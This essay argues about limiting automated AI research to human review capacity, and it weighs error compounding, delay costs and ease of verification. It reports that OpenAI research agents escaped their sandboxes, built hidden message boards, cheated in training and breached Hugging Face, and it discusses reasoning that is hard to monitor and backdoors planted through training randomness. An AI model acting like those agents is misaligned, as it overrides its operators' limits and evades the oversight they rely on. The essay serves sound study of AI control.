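AI research produces the systems that will do the next round of AI research, so an error in one round can affect all the later ones. Suppose each step of a research programme builds on the one before, and a share e of steps contain an undetected error. The chance that a chain of n steps contains at least one such error is then 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. In the dilution example, e was about 1% with careful review and 4% with hurried review, and it would be 5% with no review.

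| Steps in the chain | Careful review (1%) | Hurried review (4%) | No review (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 34% | 40% |
| 20 | 18% | 56% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 87% | 92% |

With hurried review, a hidden error becomes more likely than not after 17 steps. Careful review only delays that point to 69 steps.

The obvious objection is that mistakes in research tend to come to light. If a training trick doesn't work, the next team to rely on it will probably notice. If each later step exposes a tenth of the errors still hidden, the expected number of hidden errors levels off at about 0.1 with careful review and 0.4 with hurried review. Ordinary bugs probably behave more like this, so the compounding argument is fairly weak for them.

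The case for keeping the limit is stronger for flaws in a model's aims, because those needn't lower any score. A model that has learned to cheat on its tests will do better on them. If later steps never expose such flaws, they will accumulate, and a flawed model that helps to train its successor might pass them on.

The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment shows part of this process. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company began training several research models in May and June, none of which it intended to release. Many of the training environments were supposed to prevent the agents from accessing the internet or communicating with one another, but the agents found ways to do both. In one training run, elaborate cheating became more common and the training then reinforced it. OpenAI says this may have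 contributed to one model's later behavior. In July, after OpenAI had unknowingly wiped the agents' improvised message board, agents running on that model built a new one.

The flaw in this case passed from a model's training into its later behaviour, and people saw some of the signs but didn't understand them. The argument is that automated research would pass flaws from one generation of models to the next, which didn't happen here. Nobody has shown it happening in a real laboratory on a comparable scale, and OpenAI's explanation of what caused the flaw in this case is tentative.

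### How late people noticed

The same incident left an unusually detailed record of what people saw and when. OpenAI's technical report dates the first sighting to around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in a hacking evaluation that were using an internal software service as a message board. The on-call team advised that the run didn't have to stop.

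The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it, and they took it offline. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems only on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

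Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the alert that led OpenAI to understand what was happening. The scale took longer to establish. Investigators found that roughly 700 agents had taken part in the attack over six days, although people had previously believed that only one or two had, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators were two people from METR (2026) and one from the research group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, so the account of the earlier warning signs relies mainly on OpenAI's own statements.

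This is good evidence that people can lose track of what their agents are doing, but weaker evidence for a review-based limit. People looked more than once, and either didn't understand what they saw or didn't get it to the people who needed to know. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response in early July didn't know how the agents were communicating. A rule requiring someone to look at the work would not have changed much if that person had let it pass, as the on-call team did in June. Requiring a full explanation before evaluations could resume might have helped.

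OpenAI has mostly responded with faster automated monitoring. Its AI monitors, which read models' written reasoning, were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI calculates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a small limit based on human review, since the agents can continue only if a person has worked out what they are doing. But OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems, which would remove the person from that decision.

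### A delay can be ended, and some failures can't be undone

If a laboratory waits three months for its reviewers and they find nothing wrong, it has lost three months and can speed up the next day. But if it doesn't wait and builds a system that resists correction, it may not be able to undo the mistake. People can now return to an earlier model, retrain the current one or pause. Lermen argues that a strongly superhuman system with the wrong aims might hide its intentions and prevent its own replacement, in which case these options might not be available.

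Lermen expects the time for noticing such a problem to be short. On top of the seven-month doubling in computing capacity, better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The two rates combine as 1/7 + 1/8, which gives a doubling of effective computing power roughly every 3.7 months. People who are three months behind with their reviews are therefore studying systems almost a full doubling behind the ones in training. (Twice the computing power doesn't make a model twice as capable, so this is only a rough guide to how out of date they are.)

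The July incident was mostly recoverable. OpenAI isolated the main model involved, revoked the agents' access and held back its largest planned training run, but nobody can undo the copying of private data. The reversibility argument is about a case where such measures fail, which nobody has yet seen. People who think that case unlikely will see little value in waiting. On The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *AI:AM Highlights* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee compared rogue agents to weeds, rats and computer viruses, describing them as a new nuisance that is more dangerous than before, but not dramatically so. He doesn't expect an intelligence explosion, the runaway acceleration that could leave people too little time to react.

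Delay also does permanent harm, since the people who would have benefited in the meantime don't get that time back. But even if that harm is small, the reversibility argument supports any way of slowing research, including a pause or a cap on computing power. Human review has the advantage that people spend the delay looking for problems, whereas a pause during which nobody examines anything only postpones the risk.

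By the same argument, a uniform limit would probably waste reviewers' time. They should take the most care before steps that are hard to undo, such as giving a new model broad access to the company's systems or letting it train its successor. A failed experiment on a small model is easy to discard and doesn't need the same four hours of review.

### Results that nobody has absorbed

Mathematics became a test case for the understanding argument in 2026, when AI began solving major open problems faster than people could read the solutions. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026), which Terence Tao published as a guest post, argues that mathematics exists mainly to produce understanding rather than answers alone. "Technical debt" is a programmer's term for shortcuts that make later work harder.

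Cohn argues that people can't acquire deep understanding passively, from a book, a tutor or anything else. They have to work through the ideas themselves, so a discovery is only one step in the whole community's effort to absorb it. The essay's example is Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Other mathematicians haven't been able to fully understand the proof, so even if it is valid, it has had little of the influence one would hope for. AI solutions may be correct and contain original ideas, but Cohn often finds them cryptic, messy and exhausting to read.

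Cohn also claims that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know, and this applies to steering AI research. A manager who doesn't understand a new training method can still approve or reject it, but will find it much harder to suggest an alternative or to notice that the research is aimed at the wrong question.

The case for keeping the limit doesn't depend on AI making mistakes. In *Mathematics and AI*, Goldberg (2026) expected the results in a collection of proofs from OpenAI to be true, because computers can check them, but considered it an open question whether the accompanying manuscripts would give people any insight. Celik and Al-Hashimi put the collection at more than 700 manuscripts. Researchers at a laboratory with a perfect checking machine would have the same problem, because they would know that their results were right without knowing what to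 make of them.

Software teams can lose their understanding in a similar way. Willison (2026) quotes a story from Margaret-Anne Storey about a student team that, by the seventh or eighth week of a project, couldn't make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but Storey found that nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to fit together. This is one anecdote about students, but it shows what "unable to steer" means in practice.

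As a sceptic could point out, people have never really understood why large neural networks behave as they do, and have built better ones anyway. But human researchers at least knew what they had tried, why they had tried it and what they expected to happen. When agents choose the experiments and interpret the results, people can lose that knowledge as well.

Some mathematicians disagree about the remedy. András Juhász argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the field should preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but not keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want mathematicians to use AI to interpret and organise what AI produces. If they are right, mathematicians should respond to a backlog of unread results by putting more effort into explaining them, and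 need not slow discovery.

The understanding argument is persuasive for mathematics, where an unread theorem can sit in a database for years without hurting anyone. An AI laboratory, however, may use an unread result in its next model within days. Like the case for decision gates, the argument therefore supports waiting before using results but gives little reason to stop agents from finding them.

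### Are reviewers who know less than the AI any use?

All four arguments assume that human review accomplishes something. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026) warns that research mathematicians, most of whom built their careers on being able to keep up, will soon find that they can't. Ronacher describes the same difficulty in software, where it is hard to say what a person would add if the most capable machine has reviewed the code as critically as possible.

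Review makes little difference if reviewers are weak enough. If they catch 10% of the wrong results instead of 80%, 4.5% of results contain an undetected error, compared with 5% without any review. Over 20 steps, the chance of at least one undetected error falls only from 64% to 60%. That reduction is too small to justify holding back an entire laboratory, so the arguments from dilution and compounding become much weaker once reviewers can no longer judge the work.

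Reviewers can contribute without outthinking the AI. Celik and Al-Hashimi point out that a machine can completely verify a proof even though the formal statement it proves isn't quite the problem people meant. Someone who could never have found the proof may still spot the mismatch. In AI research, a person can similarly ask whether an experiment tested the intended question, or whether the laboratory wants the ability that the experiment produced.

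Some warning signs are easy to spot. In late May, it took no special skill to see that an OpenAI agent was on the internet when it shouldn't have been. Some of the agents wrote in their reasoning that what the others were doing was unethical. But reviewers can use such evidence only while they can read it, which may be getting harder. According to The Cognitive Revolution, OpenAI's own documentation shows that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

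The case for a review-based limit is strongest while people can still judge most of the work. It will weaken if they lose that ability, unless AI can help them keep it. Reviewers who can't tell good work from bad can still say no, which some people find reassuring, but rejecting work at random would only slow the research down.

### Who has actually proposed this?

Naito proposes almost exactly this kind of limit. An institution would estimate the load of each submission from features it can count, such as pages, claims and references, and would admit no more for review than its reviewers can handle. Submitters who exceed the cap could still get in by waiting. In simulations with assumed numbers, load exceeds capacity a median of three years later with this limit than with strengthening review alone. Naito presents it as a way to gain time. But the proposal is meant for patent offices, courts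 and journals, and it requires open submission, which excludes a laboratory that runs its own agents.

Celik and Al-Hashimi's decision gates come close to a review-based limit for research in general, although an accountable person can let unexamined work through by accepting the debt. Ronacher describes throttling as one option for software projects and doesn't propose it for AI laboratories. For automated AI research, Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing whether people understand the work. These audits would become a review-based limit if the research had to stop whenever people failed them.

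Most people calling for AI to slow down want something broader than a limit set by human review. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in August 2026 that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", which could mean almost any way of slowing AI down. By early September, Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, was reluctantly leaning towards some form of pause. Labenz also suggested that companies agree to limit how much computation a model can do before it has to put its thinking into words. That would help to keep models' reasoning readable, but wouldn't make anyone wait for a person to read it. Lee wants AI to slow down but opposes a legally required pause.

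OpenAI says it will pace capabilities "when needed" to keep its monitoring, alignment and security ahead of the risks. Under that standard, a laboratory could run its research as fast as its automated safeguards allowed, even if people reviewed very little of it.

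## What would a slower pace cost, and when would it be worth paying?

If human review slows AI research, everything the research makes possible arrives later. The most serious loss is probably medical. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts the world's deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Nobody has measured how many of those deaths more advanced AI could prevent. But if it could prevent one in ten, each year of delay would mean about 6 million avoidable deaths.

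In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive argues for slowing down despite this cost, which he feels personally (Amodei, 2026). He says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later.

A limit on research wouldn't take away the AI that people already have. Hospitals and companies could keep finding uses for today's models, and the laboratory could rent out the computing power its agents no longer used. New treatments also have to go through clinical trials, which is one reason Bostrom doubts that even very advanced AI would reduce death rates quickly. Delaying a discovery by a year usually delays its trial by a year too, but patients lose less if there is already a long queue for trials, because the discovery would have had to wait anyway.

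### When safety research has to wait too

A review-based limit that covered alignment research would also delay work meant to make AI safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) offers a way to estimate the harm, using a model of a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The model's starting assumptions come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, at full speed, AI takes 18 months to get from automating all software engineering to beating top experts at virtually everything, and there is a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of it during that time.

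The group also judges that strict safety rules could lower the risk to about 40%. Gan treats those rules as a one-year pause at the start, during which safety research continues, and calculates that each month of that research would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger.

If safety research goes only half as fast during that year, the same equation gives a risk of about 57% instead of 40%. If safety research stops altogether, the risk is about 76%, slightly higher than with no pause, because the existing model has been in use for another year and nobody has learned anything that would make the next one safer.

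In Gan's terms, slowing down does not reduce the danger of each step to a stronger model, because the laboratory still takes every step. Slowing down for review might be an exception, since reviewers use the delay to look for flaws.

It would probably be better to move alignment results to the front of the review queue than to exempt alignment research from the limit. People will rely on those results when they decide whether the next model is safe, so an undetected error in them could do more harm than almost any other. If alignment results are reviewed first, most of the delay would fall on capability research.

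### The break-even calculation

Let b be the benefit that more advanced AI would bring each year, D the delay in years, and L the size of the loss if something goes irreversibly wrong. The delay costs D × b. If it lowers the chance of the loss by Δp, it saves Δp × L on average, so it is worth paying when

Δp > D × b / L

If the loss is worth 100 years of benefits, a one-year delay has to lower the chance of it by more than one percentage point. (This is the reversibility argument with numbers in it.)

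This formula is easy to apply to a delay that Anthropic has adopted. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly short. Assuming 100 years of benefits, a 14-day delay has to cut the chance of disaster by only 0.04 percentage points, or about one in 2,600. Over six generations of models, the number Häggström supposes, the delays would total 84 days and have to cut it by about 0.23 points. These reductions are small, but the delay could still fail to achieve them if people learn nothing in two weeks.

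A review-based limit sets D indirectly, through how far the agents' output exceeds review capacity. The fictitious laboratory with 400 reviewers produces 20,000 results a week and can carefully review 2,000. If every result needs that review, a year of unrestricted research takes ten years, and the nine-year delay has to lower the risk by more than nine points. If only one result in five needs full review, the same research takes two years, and the one-year delay has to lower the risk by more than one point. Both delays are probably overestimates, because a laboratory would drop its least promising experiments first. Even so, the length of the delay depends greatly on how much of the work people insist on reviewing.

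Gan's preferred policy passes the test easily. The laboratory spends a year on safety research alone, then develops its models at the original speed. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. Customers get nothing until the 30 months are over, and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The risk is 8% instead of 75%, even if safety research is about a third less productive than Gan's fitted estimate.

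Thirteen percent of five years is about eight months of average service. Giving that up for a 67-point reduction in risk is worthwhile if we would lose more than about one year of service in a catastrophe. Many people think 75% is far too high, and Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5% to 10%. If the risk starts at 5% and the policy reduces it in the same proportion, the policy is worthwhile if we would lose more than about 14 years of service, which still seems a low threshold.

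The weak point is the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured in these terms. A review-based limit would also do much less than Gan's policy, because it would slow capability research without moving any chips to safety research, unless the laboratory separately decided to do that.

### How much the future counts

The figure of 100 years reflects a choice about how much to value future benefits. If people value benefits r percent less for each year of delay, an endless stream of them is worth 100/r years of benefits today.

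| Yearly discount rate | Value of losing all future benefits | Reduction in risk that justifies a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33 years of benefits | 3 points |
| 1% | 100 years | 1 point |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 0.1 points |

With no discounting, the loss has no upper limit. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly argues that a future in which humanity never dies out is then infinitely better than one in which it does, but that with discounting, faster growth can be worth having even if extinction eventually follows. If civilisation could last a billion years and every year counted equally, lowering the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 10 million years. The formula is therefore little help to anyone who doesn't discount, because it justifies almost any delay that lowers the risk.

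Bostrom goes to the other extreme and counts only people alive now. They can expect to live about 40 more years on average. He assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could raise this to 1,400 years by ending ageing. Building it immediately would then give them a longer life expectancy than never building it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

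The case for building superintelligence immediately is much weaker when the alternative is waiting. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the yearly death rate after superintelligence is built (1/1,400), and r the continuous yearly rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom's equations imply that some delay is worthwhile if the starting risk exceeds (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). That threshold is about 19% if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, and 3.4% if it halves the risk each year.

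The published tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the best delay for many combinations, including these:

| Yearly fall in risk from safety work | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

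In the first row, nobody uses the delay to reduce the risk. Waiting makes no sense if the risk will be the same next year, even if that risk is a 50% chance of killing everyone.

Bostrom says that these numbers don't imply any particular policy. He notes that the risk in the 97% threshold can also mean the share of people expected to die. By the same calculation, it would then be better to kill 97% of humanity for certain if the other 3% gained a life expectancy of 1,400 years, which almost nobody would accept. But even when the calculation ignores future generations, a delay of months or years is often the best option, provided that safety work makes good progress.

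### How fast would research go without a limit?

The value of a delay also depends on how quickly AI would otherwise improve. If it improves gradually, people get years to see what goes wrong at each stage, and one more year adds little. If most of the improvement comes within a few months, they don't get that chance unless something slows the research down. In Gan's full-speed scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last 3 of the 18 months. (A fast phase also raises the cost of delay, because each month of waiting holds back more progress.)

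People who follow AI closely disagree about which of these to expect. In a November interview, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20%, and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

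Their main disagreement is about a software-only explosion, in which computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed, but AI systems get so much better at using them that each generation speeds up work on the next. For an explosion to happen, this loop has to continue through many rounds of large improvements. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that it will, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

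Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to automate the whole AI research process in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. Many expect slower progress because today's models need far more data than people do to learn something. Kokotajlo expects such weaknesses to disappear fairly quickly once research speeds up.

A 20% chance of an explosion and a 50% chance may not call for different policies. Suppose a one-year delay lowers the chance of disaster by ten points if an explosion happens, and does nothing otherwise. The delay then lowers the overall chance of disaster by two points at 20% and by five at 50%, so it passes the one-point test either way. If people discount the future at 3% a year, the requirement rises to three points, and the delay passes only at 50%.

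Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, but on these assumptions the 20% estimate alone doesn't justify that conclusion. It also takes a reason such as heavy discounting or a belief that the same delay would do more good later. Patel's subtitle for the episode suggests one such reason, that if AI development stops now, "people still won't understand what's at stake".

The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in the same month. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

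Their biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI is already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Several simple extrapolations give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their fuller model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, has a median of February 2027. These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

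The group's forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed in the group's best-known scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But in August 2026, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one inferred in November. The forecasters say they don't really know why the model was so wrong.

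In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) also expects rapid progress, arguing that AI research has many measurable targets, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Systems that are good at this one kind of work could therefore make as much progress in a year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) argues that change will probably be gradual, and calls this "lossy self-improvement". Lambert's reasons are that the work AI can automate is too narrow to speed up everything, that adding parallel agents brings diminishing returns, and that resource shortages and company politics will remain. Lambert expects experiments to go ten times faster soon, but doesn't expect the same speedup in forming hypotheses and building intuition. On this view, human understanding will be the main bottleneck because people will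 get only slightly better at it.

If that is right, limiting research to the pace of human review would have few drawbacks but add little protection, unless laboratories tried to do without people who understand the work.

Lambert was surprised that three other researchers who shared many of the same technical doubts had such short timelines. According to an AI-written summary that Lambert published, John Schulman expects AI to make AI researchers ten times as productive in about two years, while Charlie O'Neill expects this to take five to ten years. O'Neill's reason is that somebody has to absorb the results and decide what to try next.

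The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan is a well-known advocate of treating AI as a "normal technology" that spreads gradually. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he defends that view "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. Past gradual change is therefore weak evidence against an explosion, since an explosion is the case in which he would expect the pattern to fail.

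### Too early or too late

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology with bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and Amodei now believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

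Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants to slow down during what he describes as the most treacherous stretch. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years, which is longer than the American lead over China. Lifland would therefore pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

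Bostrom also warns that if a delay comes too early, people may conclude it was pointless and refuse a later one. Extra time should also be more useful once the dangerous system exists and researchers can study it directly. Bostrom expects weeks or months of very rapid safety progress at that point, then perhaps a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. He advises moving quickly towards advanced AI and pausing briefly before deploying it fully.

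This fits automated AI research badly, because much of the danger may come before deployment. OpenAI never intended to release several of the models involved in the July incident. In Gan's scenario, research at full speed exceeds the permitted monthly level of danger from month 13 of 18, and a pause that begins later can't undo the risk already taken. AI moves through the upper half of its capability range in the last three months, so a board that meets quarterly could miss nearly all of it.

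Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that people worry far too much about acting too early. In Grace's view, the harm from slowing AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from slowing it too little, and a halt is unlikely to last forever because people won't forget about something so valuable. This is persuasive if the possible loss is equivalent to thousands of years of benefits, but less so if an early halt uses up the support that a later one would need.

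A limit tied to review capacity avoids part of the problem, because nobody has to predict when the fast phase will begin. While the fictitious laboratory's agents produce fewer than 2,000 results a week, the limit doesn't slow research. At 4,000 it halves the speed of research, and the slowdown increases as output grows. Erdil and Kokotajlo could both accept this rule without settling their argument.

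But the number of results isn't a good measure of danger. Anthropic already has more code than its people can easily review, so a strict limit might slow research today, even though Erdil thinks current models don't yet justify a pause. A laboratory could also make a dangerous advance with a handful of large experiments. The limit wouldn't slow that laboratory, although someone would at least have looked at the results.

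Laboratories could reduce the first problem by applying the limit only to models above a capability threshold, of the kind IFP wants to use for moving resources to safer work. Somebody would then have to choose the threshold, which raises a smaller version of the timing question. Laboratories would still have to start training reviewers before models reach the threshold, because reviewers need months to learn the work. If training starts only when the fast phase begins, the first new reviewers may not be ready until that phase is over.

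## Is checking research easier than producing it?

A review-based limit slows research more when results take longer to check. If the fictitious laboratory could cut careful review from four hours to 24 minutes without missing more errors, its 400 reviewers could keep up with all 20,000 results a week, and the limit would not slow research at all. Many researchers expect something like this because they think checking a result is generally much easier than producing it.

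### Where the claim comes from

Computer science has a precise version of the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Suppose a puzzle has 100 switches and a list of rules about how they may be set. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, or about 10³⁰, and finding one that obeys every rule may mean trying an enormous number of them. Checking a proposed setting takes one pass down the list. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class it can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would mean that those problems are harder to solve than to check.

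*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) extended the idea to research. Leike, then at OpenAI, wanted to build an AI system that does alignment research, so that people could evaluate its work instead of doing their own. This only helps if evaluating is easier, and Leike argued that it usually is, just as spectators can see who is winning a match they couldn't play in and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build.

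Leike's best numbers come from NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Writing a paper for it takes at least 1,000 hours, while reviewing one takes 12 hours, with four reviewers spending three hours each. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject.

Much of that agreement would be expected by chance. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, two committees that decided at random would agree 62.5% of the time. With 77% agreement, the second committee would still reject nearly half of the papers the first had accepted. Three hours is also often too little time to find out whether a paper's results are correct, though it is enough to judge whether the paper deserves a place at a conference.

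Leike doesn't claim that any of this proves alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce, but offers an argument specific to that field. If alignment research were as hard to evaluate as to produce, a person who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again. So anyone who expects human alignment research to succeed already assumes that people can evaluate it.

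There are exceptions, several of which Leike lists. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is yours. Work designed to fool the reviewer may be much harder to check than honest work. For example, a malicious AI could plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on) in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. If code might be dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

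### Flaws that nobody thinks to look for

The comparison with NP is weaker than it appears, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. For other problems, checking can be far harder. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will. This example is also limited evidence, since a reviewer can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop. A laboratory can similarly require its agents to present their work in a form people can check.

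In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth makes the more practical objection that people who delegate work often don't know what to pay attention to. For example, a desk and screen can look fine in the shop but give their owner a sore neck for years, because few people notice that they are holding their head at an awkward angle. He thinks most household goods have flaws like this, which manufacturers have little reason to fix because buyers don't see them. He expects alignment work delegated to AI to go wrong in the same way.

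Several readers objected that although a chair may have hidden flaws, testing one is still much easier than making a better one, and people are better off buying chairs than building them. Wentworth answers that delegation can fail because of a single hard-to-check property if people's survival depends on it, no matter how many other properties are easy to check.

Both sides can be right, because Leike is mostly talking about how many hours checking takes, and Wentworth about whether those hours reveal the flaw. A review-based limit works only if reviewers have enough time and can find the flaws in that time. If they spend four hours on every result but never think to ask about the random numbers, they have followed the rule, and eight hours wouldn't help. For most products this hardly matters, because the hidden flaws are minor. Wentworth's argument is strongest for the few results where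 one missed flaw could be disastrous.

### Which research can people evaluate?

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, gets further than either by asking how people evaluate different kinds of research. In what he calls "number go up" work, they ask whether some precise measure improved, such as how well a model predicts text from the internet. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis fits the data. Those questions are fuzzier, but scientists have a good record of settling them, which Carlsmith credits to experiments and formal methods such as mathematical proof. Conceptual research has neither, so people can only think about it and argue, as they do in philosophy, and they often still disagree.

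Capability research has a lot of "number go up" work and some normal science. Alignment research includes both, along with conceptual work. A team can measure how often a model cheats and try to reduce the number. It can run an experiment to see whether penalising bad intentions in a model's written reasoning removes the cheating or only hides it. Somebody also has to argue that the evidence as a whole shows a new model is safe to use, and that argument is partly conceptual.

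Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental part. He expects that automation to help with the conceptual part too, for instance by testing evaluation methods on questions whose answers researchers already know. He also points out that undetected mistakes matter more in alignment, where a laboratory might not get a second try.

He also weakens Leike's numbers by pointing out that reviewers judge work partly by what they know about its author. A programmer who reads a colleague's code looks for innocent mistakes, because colleagues rarely hide bugs on purpose. People have less reason to assume this about an AI agent, so the same code may take longer to check when an agent wrote it. The 12 hours at NeurIPS were for papers by people who were mostly trying to get things right.

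### A faster training program

The claim that checking is easier holds up best for work like making a program run faster. Anthropic gives each new model the same task of speeding up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

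A computer checks the result by running the new program, timing it and applying a fixed set of correctness checks. No person has to understand how the program works, and checking a clever program takes no longer than checking a simple one. People have to write the correctness checks only once, and Anthropic has used the same ones for every model. The new program might still go wrong in a way the checks don't cover, for instance on a much larger model, but a laboratory that used it there would probably notice.

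According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, the AI researcher spent months tuning the training of a small language model by hand, then let an agent work on it for a single night. The agent found improvements he had missed, some of which affected one another in ways a person could easily overlook. Karpathy now thinks that researchers should take themselves out of the loop wherever an objective measure exists, and that those at the big laboratories trust their own intuition too much. He doesn't extend this advice to work without such a measure, where he finds that models are worse.

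### A proof that a computer has checked

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge published no paper, only code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

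The code ran to about 17 million lines, and the groups that maintain Lean and its shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, confirmed the proof the next day. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had said such a check must answer:

- Does the formal statement mean the same as the hypothesis that mathematicians care about?
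- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement and not some other one?
- Does it exploit a bug in the core of Lean itself?

A computer does nearly all the work on the middle two questions. People still have to answer the first, but they need to read only the statement and the definitions it depends on, which are far shorter than the proof. In this case the statement came from Mathlib, so mathematicians didn't have to rely on Alpöge or Claude to have written it correctly.

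Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version of the proof would be about 60,000 pages long. At 10 pages a day and 250 working days a year, one mathematician would need 24 years to read it. Alpöge suspects that most of it is unnecessary, but someone would still have to identify which parts.

When a referee reads a proof line by line, checking it and learning from it are largely the same job. With Lean, checking takes almost no human effort, but learning is about as slow as before. Torres reports that the journalist Konstantin Kakaes expected mathematicians to accept the proof before anyone understood it, and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling its ideas to take years. People can therefore safely leave most of this proof unread if the purpose of human review is to catch errors, but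 most of the review is still to be done if the purpose is to keep people able to steer the research.

On the same day, another mathematician's human-written, 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis appeared. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. One serious error is enough to invalidate a proof, so finding a fault can be much quicker than confirming that every step is correct.

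Lean can't check most results in AI research, because few of them are theorems. A laboratory could use it to prove that a program meets its specification, but not that a new mix of training data will produce a better model.

### A method that makes a model honest

Suppose an agent reports that a new training method makes a model honest. A reviewer could quickly and cheaply run two public benchmarks, MASK and DeceptionBench, which test whether a model lies under different kinds of pressure. But the agent claimed that the model is honest, and good scores on two tests are only a proxy for that.

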